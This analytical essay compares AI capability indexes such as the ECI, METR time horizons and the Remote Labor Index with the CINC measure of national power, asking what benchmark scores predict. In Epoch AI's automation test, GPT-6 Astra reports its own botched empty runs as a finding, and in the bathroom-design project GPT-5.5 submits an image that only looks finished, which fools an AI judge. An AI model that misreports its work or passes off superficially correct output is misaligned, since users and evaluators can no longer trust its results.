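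Krakauer instead divided models into eras and looked at four older benchmarks within each. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend, because one odd model could cause the whole drop. The benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, so the remaining differences in scores were largely luck, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

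### The second component

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gives positive weights to tasks that a model carries out over many steps, and negative weights to vision and mathematics. These are the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer desktop | 0.35 |
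| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting what will happen in a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest all come from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore calls this component "Claudiness". It is uncorrelated with the first component by construction, so a negative weight on mathematics means that Claude models do worse at mathematics than their general level would suggest, not that they are bad at it.

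A component of borderline significance could be due to chance, but Epoch AI points out that this one matches what people believe about Anthropic's priorities. The pattern also appears in models released after the analysis. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched GPT-6.1 Sol on multi-step research workflows but was well behind it on physics problems, though this is only one comparison. The newest data in the correlation studies are Zhu's, from July 2026, so those studies don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. But the recent scores show no sign that leading models have become more alike in their strengths.

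### Two explanations for one pattern

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, so a model that improves at one thing improves at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all.

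AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

The difference matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a model with a high ECI will probably do well at summarising patient notes in Burmese for the hospital in Yangon. In the contingent world, its performance depends on whether the developer has worked on Burmese, which you can't tell from the ECI. National power resembles the contingent world, since a government that wants both steel and soldiers has to pay for each.

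Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on multi-step coding tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy such data if all skills improved together. But training on one industry's tasks might also improve a model's work in others, so the spending isn't conclusive.

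A benchmark that tested something unusual, which no developer had trained for, could help tell the two worlds apart. In the deep world, models would rank on it much as they do on other benchmarks. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. And benchmarks attract the most attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

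A developer could test this more directly by training copies of one model on different kinds of task. If a copy trained only on accounting also got better at physics, that would favour the deep world, in which one general ability lies behind the scores. If it improved only at accounting, that would favour the contingent world, in which the scores reflect separate abilities. Correlations between finished models can't replace this experiment, because developers have usually trained those models on many kinds of task at once.

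### One factor or three

Factor analysis is closely related to component analysis, but it uses only the variation in scores that the tests share. Studies that apply it to AI models have not agreed on how many abilities lie behind the scores.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found one strong general factor. It explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for general intelligence in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across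 156 models and ten benchmarks.

The one-factor and three-factor results are more alike than they sound. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension and reasoning factors correlate at 0.51, so a model that is good at one tends to be good at the other. Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor alone fitted their data poorly, so they added a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The three-factor result is also less well supported. On a common measure of fit for which Ilić and Gignac require at least 0.95, it reached only 0.70, although a second method, better suited to small samples, produced similar groups of tasks.

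Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The factor for predicting text is based on four tests of raw text prediction and grammar, and Ilić and Gignac had no such tests. Nine of their twelve tests came from one large multiple-choice exam, MMLU, so it is less surprising that the results agree. They accept that the similarity of the tests may have somewhat inflated their general factor.

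Burnell and colleagues also found a sign that abilities can move in opposite directions. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). A single ability can't go up and down at once, so this favours the contingent world, although the models also differed in other ways and there were only 29.

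The ADeLe Team, who build detailed profiles of what AI models can do, blame the conflicting results on narrow sets of tests and the rapid turnover of models. They add that factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, can't appear as a factor.

This seriously limits the reply to the comparison with CINC. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for storing long-term memories. If all models scored zero, a factor analysis would find no memory factor, and it could still find a single general factor even though every model had the same severe weakness. A headline score based on that factor might rank the models perfectly and still overstate how general their ability is.

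Researchers would also need more than the scores to name the factor accurately. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that averaging several reasoning tests doesn't show that the average measures reasoning. Researchers should also check that the average correlates with abilities that theory connects to reasoning, such as working memory, and that the tests don't measure unrelated abilities.

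A single number works quite well for comparing models with one another. Zhu took 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks and predicted their scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and computing work from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, predictions from the average are typically off by about 9.5 points and predictions from the three factors by about 8.7. The three factors had no advantage when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

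So one number is almost as accurate as three, but a typical miss of 9.5 points is large next to the gaps between leading models. It could easily reverse the order of two models 3 points apart on a headline score, and using three factors wouldn't prevent this. Someone who needs to know how well a model does a particular kind of work should look at a test of that work.

### Four abilities, with people included

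Adding people to the data exposes weaknesses that models share. Most people find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and do no better than chance on the science questions of GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can fit both patterns. A version of the ECI from September 2026 therefore uses four abilities instead of one. It also treats nine levels of human skill, from the average person to committees of experts, as additional models.

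Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in its own proportions, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The builders named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every human level |
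| Agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps) | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but without results for current models |

The second row is weaker evidence of scientific skill than it seems. On the chemistry test, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model 81%, largely because the questions reward broad recall and each expert knows only part of the subject. The last row provides almost no information about current models, because evaluators stopped running those old tests around the middle of 2024.

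The four-ability version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a one-ability version does, leading by about 1,000 points on a measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. Some of this lead probably comes from the human results, which a single scale handles worst, so it doesn't show that four abilities are needed to compare models with each other. Zhu's much smaller gain is better evidence on that question.

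The method also estimates each model's four abilities from little data. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and a typical model has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same calculation produced two different sets of abilities. The runs still disagreed after the builders added a rule that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The runs agreed only after the builders also assumed that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before.

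Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently but fitted the scores just as well. In those four runs, the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence, while in agentic capabilities they are close to passing every human level. The comparison with people is therefore much less certain than it looks in the table. Models' weakness on visual puzzles is easier to believe, because it shows up in the raw scores.

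*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) explains why a single scale can work for comparing language models with each other but fail when people are included. Human brains resemble each other, and so do language models, so each group has a common scale, but the two scales match poorly. Lewis illustrates the mismatch with an imagined bat scientist who describes humans as having "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

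### What a point on the scale means

Lewis's main objection would still apply even if all models shared one ability. Benchmark scores can show which of two models is more capable, but he argues they can't show by how much, so a point on the ECI has no fixed meaning.

The size of an ECI point depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten points of ECI take a model from 50% to 73%, and ten more take it from 73% to 88%. The formula treats these steps as equal, but if scores rose in a straight line with capability, the first would be about one and a half times as large as the second. The data don't show which curve is right. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried both, the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line cut off at the ends explained 86.8%.

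He concedes that this choice alone changes little. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the plain rank order of the models, so any reasonable curve would give a similar picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles and science questions should rise with ability in the same way. If they don't, we can't use the method to tell whether models have started improving faster or the benchmarks have changed.

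Lewis applies this to the middle of 2024, when the ECI began to rise faster. Developers had started to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Evaluators were also publishing many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, at which these models excel. The ECI may have risen faster because progress sped up, or because the index had come to favour the new models' strengths. Lewis calls his evidence for the second explanation far from conclusive.

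His objection mostly doesn't affect the order of the models, but it casts doubt on claims about how far apart they are and how fast they are improving. A different curve could change the size of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5, but it could not put GPT-5 ahead.

CINC has a related problem. One point of CINC is exactly a hundredth of the world's total, averaged over six indicators. But nobody knows how much power a point represents, or whether going from 1% to 2% matters as much as going from 20% to 21%.

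One reader of Lewis's essay replied that practically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. Another pointed out that temperature, his model of a good scale, isn't so simple either, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers manage anyway by asking narrower questions and checking whether their measurements predict the results they need. A further defence is that the ECI correlates at 0.85 with METR's time horizons. The correlation supports the order of the models, but it can't show that the steps are equal, because two scales can agree closely on order and still space the models differently.

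Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and publishes curves that turn it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

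## Whether the number predicts what happens

A university can check its entrance exam by comparing applicants' marks with the degrees they later earn. This tests what psychologists call predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome that wasn't used to compute it. The same check works for an index of power or a headline AI score. If an index of power reliably predicted the winners of wars, most people would accept it even if steel production seemed an odd thing to include.

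### Who won the wars

Beckley tested several measures of power on wars and smaller military disputes between 1816 and 2010. For each measure, he calculated how often the side that was ahead won.

| Measure | 54 wars | 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78% | 70% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so all three measures have some predictive value. Beckley's own measure does best, and CINC does about as well as GDP even though it produces country rankings that he calls nonsensical.

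The lead of Beckley's measure in wars is less impressive in whole numbers. It correctly predicted 42 of the 54 winners, and CINC predicted 38. Even in the most favourable case for Beckley, where the measures differed on only four wars and his was right in all four, a fair coin would give one measure or the other all four wars one time in eight. The disputes are better evidence because there are more of them. Beckley's measure correctly predicted about 16 more winners than CINC. If the two differed on 60 disputes, his was right in 38 and CINC in 22, and luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty.

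The record of wars is also a hard test for any index. A government that expects to lose badly will often give in before the fighting starts, so few of the most lopsided disputes become wars. In the wars that do occur, both sides thought they had a chance. Capabilities may therefore matter more in world politics than a success rate of 70% suggests.

### Barely better than guessing

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the capability ratio, which is one side's CINC as a share of the two sides' total, is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes end. For the invented State A and State B, the ratio would be 23.3 ÷ (23.3 + 12.5), or 65%.

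Both findings can be true, because the two studies tested different predictions. Beckley's percentages cover only conflicts that somebody won. His 276 disputes are a small part of the standard dataset of more than 2,000, and most of the rest ended in stalemate. Carroll and Kenkel tried to predict stalemates as well as victories, and they compared the ratio's predictions with guesses based on how common each outcome is.

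An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Out of 1,000 disputes, 800 end in stalemate and 200 have a winner. The side with the higher CINC wins 64% of those 200, as in Beckley's table. A common way to grade a forecast is the log loss:

loss = −ln(probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened)

A forecast that gave 100% to the right outcome has a loss of zero, and the loss grows as that probability shrinks.

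| Forecast | Stalemate | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CINC | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.639 |
| With CINC | 80% | 12.8% | 7.2% | 0.631 |

Knowing which side has the higher CINC reduces the loss by 1.2%. The same information picks the winner 64% of the time when there is one, but it barely helps here because most of the uncertainty is about whether either side will win. A forecaster who had to name a single outcome would say "stalemate" every time, with or without CINC.

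### The same data, used better

Carroll and Kenkel then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the data behind CINC. The capability ratio combines twelve numbers, six for each side, into one, using weights that Singer and his colleagues fixed in advance. Carroll and Kenkel instead used machine-learning algorithms to find the combinations of the separate indicators that best predicted how past disputes had ended. DOE gives the probability of a victory for each side and of a stalemate. Unlike an average with fixed weights, it can reflect how indicators depend on each other, for instance if soldiers count for little without the industry to equip them.

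They report that the DOE score predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio does. The ratio predicts very little, so even a tenfold improvement can be modest. In the invented example, it would mean reducing the loss by 12% instead of 1.2%, which leaves most of the uncertainty. But the improvement required no new data. Much of the information the ratio misses was already in CINC's six columns and was lost when they were averaged.

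The choice of measure also affects what scholars conclude about war. Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 studies that used the capability ratio as a control variable. Replacing that ratio with the DOE score usually improved the fit, both on the data used to fit the statistical models and on held-out data. They also repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues on how power and the benefits of the status quo affect conflict. With the DOE score, conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had far more power, which contradicted the original conclusion.

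Beckley objects that a score trained on outcomes can't then be used to explain them. If power means whatever combination of steel, soldiers and people has tended to win, saying that states win because they are powerful explains nothing. Testing the score on disputes held back from training doesn't answer his objection, because success would show only that the score predicts outcomes, not why states win.

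The objection is strong against using DOE scores as a theory of power. It is much weaker against using them as Carroll and Kenkel did in their replications, only to hold relative strength constant while studying something else, such as trade or democracy.

### From the ECI to time horizons

The easiest outside check on a headline AI score is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

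chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × number of doublings by which the task is shorter than the horizon))

A model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. Task length is the time a human needs, and the model may need only minutes. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the model should succeed 77% of the time. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so it should succeed 23% of the time.

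Ho and colleagues tested how well the method behind the ECI predicts these horizons. They fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance. The line gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR had measured about two and a quarter.

Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Six did better than the combined score, including FrontierMath at 97%, but none of the six shared more than 13 models with METR's data. SWE-Bench Verified predicted the horizons worse than assigning every model the average. That is odd for a coding test, and probably reflects how few models were available to compare. The 85% is also fragile, because it comes from about ten held-back models.

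The models also span several generations, which inflates the 85% as it inflates the correlations between benchmarks. A buyer can't use the figure to judge whether, of two models released in the same month, the one with the higher ECI also has the longer horizon.

Some of the method's errors in predicting benchmark scores were related to which company made the model, which fits Epoch AI's finding of "Claudiness". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Knowing which company made a model can therefore improve on the headline score's prediction.

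A time horizon is also a test result. METR chose tasks that it could grade and that models could attempt in a sealed environment, as benchmark makers generally do. Agreement between the ECI and the horizon is reassuring, but neither directly measures how well models do real work.

### Whether skill at software carries over

In July 2025, METR asked whether its finding about software held in other domains. It calculated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, science questions, computer use, video, robotics and self-driving. Many had no record of how long each task takes a person, so METR often had to estimate the times.

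The best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more on software and reasoning tasks, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen. Growth rates varied less. Horizons in most of these areas were doubling every two to six months, although the horizon for self-driving took around 20 months to double.

A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would trail software by about two years. In 2025, then, a horizon measured on software greatly overstated what a model could do on a desktop, though it was a fair guide to how fast models would improve there.

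The time-horizon method did worse in a more recent check, which used the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects that clients had paid for. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the projects by how long they had taken professionals and compared models' success rates across the groups. If time horizons applied, success rates should have fallen as the projects got longer, but they stayed flat or rose slightly.

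The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Human time works as a measure of difficulty within software, where a longer task is mostly more of the same kind of work, but across trades it mixes up a task's length with the kind of skill required. The Center for AI Safety says this may change as models improve.

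Computer games are another kind of unfamiliar work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report how leading models did at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game they played by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the lowest difficulty and 17% at the highest. GPT-6.1 Sol, one point lower on the ECI, won 20% at the highest, and the other models tested won almost none. Because the game is nearly ten years old and the models know a lot about it, Epoch AI's researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at its hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. So high scorers on the ECI coped with a game they could have read little about. But the best human players win about 85% of games at the original's highest difficulty and 95% at the sequel's, and no one could have predicted that gap from an ECI of 169.

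### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, is the largest test of AI on paid work among those with published results for recent models. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI.

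A model gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. One project is a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another is a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, with only the voiceover supplied. Human evaluators compare the result with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work at least as good.

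| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results date from July 2026, when the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a rate of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The comparison does not include the models that have since topped the headline indexes.

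These results support using headline scores to rank models. Newer models with higher scores automate more projects. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Their results here were also close, and the five-project difference could easily be luck.

The Index is a poor guide to a model's absolute level of performance. Claude Opus 4.8 handled one freelance project in twelve, but a business owner who reads that it scores 56 out of 100 on a measure of overall intelligence might expect it to handle about half of the work it is given. The Index isn't meant to measure the share of work a model can handle, but a reader can't tell that from the score alone.

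The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% also isn't due to the models alone. The Center for AI Safety ran the newest ones with better supporting software. Each had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, but $150 for Claude Fable 5, because its higher prices would otherwise have cut too many projects short. If every project had used the full $150, each acceptable one would have cost about $950 in computing, nearly five times what the median client paid.

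### A judge that got the order right

The Center for AI Safety came across the difference between order and level again when it tried to save money on evaluators. It built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the model's version. It adjusted the judge's strictness until the judge's acceptance rate for four older models matched that of human evaluators, then applied the judge to two newer models.

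| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it gave the newer models success rates more than double those people gave. One reason is that newer models make work that looks right. For a project that asked for a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator. The picture should have been produced from the 3D model, but that was a crude, untextured shape, and a judge that can't use the 3D software properly won't detect the mismatch.

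A formula that converts a headline score into a forecast of real results can fit last year's models but fail on this year's, even if the ranking stays correct. The line from capability to time horizon may likewise be wrong for models far more capable than those used to fit it. There are also too few results to train an AI equivalent of the DOE score, which Carroll and Kenkel trained on two centuries of disputes. The Center for AI Safety's comparison has eight models.

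### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. The organisation then built a larger test in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

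*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the results in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. At the time, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 169 to 166.

Epoch AI would have rejected each of these pieces or sent it back for changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. The models were better at coding and data analysis, where the task is clearly defined.

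Meeting 65% of the criteria can leave a model very far from finishing the job. Suppose a task has ten criteria, an employer accepts only work that meets them all, and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of acceptable work |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The rise from 65% to 80% would look like great progress on a benchmark but change almost nothing for the employer, who would benefit far more from the smaller rise from 90% to 99%. Real criteria aren't independent, and a model may meet the easy ones first, as Hong and colleagues suspect. But any job with an all-or-nothing standard will have some threshold below which a headline score can rise for a long time without anyone seeing a difference in finished work.

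In November, Hong reported on another round with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which share the top of the ECI at about 174. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though the top ECI score had risen five points since October. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the index's launch, a five-point rise corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon.

The test is small and covers one unusual employer, whose staff were judging whether software could do their own jobs. Like the Intelligence Index, it leaves out tasks that have become too easy. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, so the result understates how much of the organisation's work models can do. The record of wars has a similar bias, since it leaves out contests the weaker side conceded without a fight.

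An employer with different work might also rank the leading models differently. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis tested recent models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores about three points higher than Astra. A software company that relied on the overall GDPx result would have picked a model that is weak at software engineering.

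### Where the gap comes from

Even Beckley's measure gets 12 of the 54 wars wrong, and better data on capabilities wouldn't fix all of these errors, because wars also depend on resolve and strategy, which a count of resources can't include. The United States had enough steel and soldiers to keep fighting in Vietnam, but it lost because its government came to think the war wasn't worth continuing, while North Vietnam's government never did. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks because its army used its tanks better, although France and its allies had at least as many.

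The evidence so far mostly doesn't support making the same excuse for headline AI scores, that they measure capability correctly and something else determines results at work. The Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI gave the models tools, instructions, time and money, and the models failed because they drew a poor ring, crowded a chart or misread an experiment. A benchmark can test for these shortcomings in skill, as the Remote Labor Index does. The Intelligence Index doesn't test 3D design, animation or audio, so this part of the gap comes from what it leaves out.

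Another part comes from how people read the numbers. Nobody can predict a model's success at a job from an ECI of 174 without also knowing how hard the job is. Epoch AI's formula could give freelance work a difficulty and a slope, like any other benchmark, and the four-ability version of the ECI already includes the Remote Labor Index. The best model in the world can then have an expected score of 16% without contradiction.

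In AI, the counterpart to strategy is how people set a model up. The Center for AI Safety found that adding the critic improved the results, though it doesn't say by how much. The same model can therefore succeed for one user and fail for another, and a score for the model alone can't predict which. The closest counterpart to a country's resolve is how much the user will spend, which is at least easy to measure.

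AI's economic impact also depends on things that no test of a model covers, such as whether a company trusts the model's work or is willing to reorganise around it. Hong and colleagues observe that this impact seems to grow more slowly than benchmark scores. If obstacles like these were the main cause, companies would often keep people on tasks that models already do to a professional standard. Epoch AI provides a small piece of evidence against that, because it partly automated a chart-making task once a model could produce an acceptable chart most of the time. But Epoch AI studies models for a living, and few employers are as eager to try new ones.

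## Who chooses the test

North Vietnam lost most of its pitched battles against American troops in the 1960s and still won the war. Its leaders studied those defeats, concluded that large units would nearly always lose to American firepower, and moved more of their resources into a guerrilla campaign, as Arreguín-Toft recounts in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001).

An opponent in war can look for the kind of fighting a strong country is bad at. Benchmarks seldom test AI models this way, because the people who choose the tests rarely want the model to fail. This is the most important difference between the two kinds of index, and it changes how to summarise a capability profile (a model's separate scores in each domain).

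### Weak countries that choose the war

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, asked how industrial powers could lose to much weaker opponents. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with an army of about 15,000, but it conceded defeat in 1954, when it had nearly 200,000 men there. Mack argued that the weaker side must first refuse to fight on the stronger side's terms. The weaker side can't invade its opponent's homeland, so it prolongs the war and inflicts losses until the opponent's politicians and voters give up.

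CINC can't predict this, because it counts a country's total resources, and the US kept most of its resources out of the Vietnam War for political reasons. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up about a quarter of one percent of the US population.

Arreguín-Toft tested how strategy affected wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger. He measured strength as population times armed forces, which is cruder than CINC, and halved the stronger side's figure because strong states have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side still had at least a five-to-one advantage. The United States had about fifty times North Vietnam's strength even after the halving.

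He then divided strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, such as guerrilla warfare, which target the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches.

These figures show that the choice of war matters a great deal, but most upsets happened without a mismatch of strategies. The two sides used opposite strategies in only about 22 of some 170 wars. The weaker side won about 14 of those and about 36 of the rest. He also counted stalemates as losses for the stronger side, which makes weak countries look more successful than they were.

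In a later book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft showed that weaker sides have won more and more often. The middle column below comes from the book, and the last column comes from the article, which used a slightly different set of wars.

| Period | Wars won by the weaker side | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
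| 1950–1999 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Both columns rise, but the rise in the last column can't explain much of the rise in the middle one. Opposite approaches became 16 percentage points more common, and they raise the weaker side's chance of winning by 39 points, from 24% to 63%. Together, these figures account for only about 6 points of the middle column's 39-point rise. Other changes must also have contributed, such as the spread of nationalism or of modern small arms.

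### One profile, three summaries

Suppose a model scores 90, 80 and 40 in three domains. The right summary depends on who picks the task:

| Who picks | What they pick | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent who wants the model to fail | The weakest domain | 40 |
| Nobody, because tasks arrive at random | Each domain equally often | 70 on average |
| A person who wants to misuse the model | The strongest domain | 90 |

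A model that scores 70 in all three domains does as well on average as this uneven one for someone with random tasks. Against an opponent who picks the weakest domain, the even model is 30 points better. If the worry is misuse, the uneven model is more dangerous because it scores 20 points higher in its strongest domain, although a would-be criminal has to want something in that domain.

All three summaries come from one formula:

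expected score = sum over domains of (chance that the chooser picks the domain × score in that domain)

An opponent who knows the profile picks the weakest domain every time. If the opponent finds that domain only half the time and otherwise picks at random, the model's expected score is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55. The weights in a headline score are therefore a guess about which tasks people will bring to the model. That guess can be wrong even when nobody is hostile. A company that has learned what the model is good at might give it 70% of its tasks from the first domain, 20% from the second and 10% from the third, for an average of 83.

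For wars, the minimum is often more accurate than CINC's average. The invented State B would want a short war, and State A a long one. Each would try to avoid the war the other prefers, so neither country's average describes the war they would fight.

### Developers choose what to publish

Developers usually publish a table of benchmark results when they release a model, and they choose which results to include. A developer that publishes only its scores of 90 and 80 shows an average of 85 without reporting a false number.

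In Google's November 2025 table of benchmark results, Gemini 3 Pro came first on nineteen benchmarks. Epoch AI remarks that such tables are now commonplace. The Algorithmic Bridge says in *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* that the model led on 95% of the tests, so the table probably had twenty. Such a table can't establish near-total dominance, because a developer can choose which benchmarks to include. If two equally good models each led on 20 of 40 benchmarks, either developer could publish a table of twenty in which its own model won nineteen.

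The choice of test mattered even though Gemini 3 Pro was a strong model and Google published at least one result in which it came second or lower. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google cited a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified as evidence of great progress on factual accuracy. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, the same model had a hallucination rate of 88%.

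A release table also includes competitors' models, and the analogy with war fits them better. Google chose the tests used to compare its own model with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it had good reason to prefer tests on which those two did badly. Google's table is therefore a poor source for judging how good GPT-5.1 is.

Developers also choose different tests, which makes their tables hard to compare. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases by six large developers over the year to October 2026. The 39 releases that reported public coding benchmarks used 26 different ones. In 24 of the 26, the task fixes in advance what the software should do, and none is described as checking whether a model would notice that the request itself was a mistake. Selective reporting explains little of this gap, since developers can't publish results from a test that nobody has made.

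A missing benchmark score isn't evidence of a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, two older benchmarks on which Indian models do best. The most likely reason is that leading models had saturated both tests. But a developer may also leave out a benchmark because it is expensive to run or doesn't suit the marketing, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

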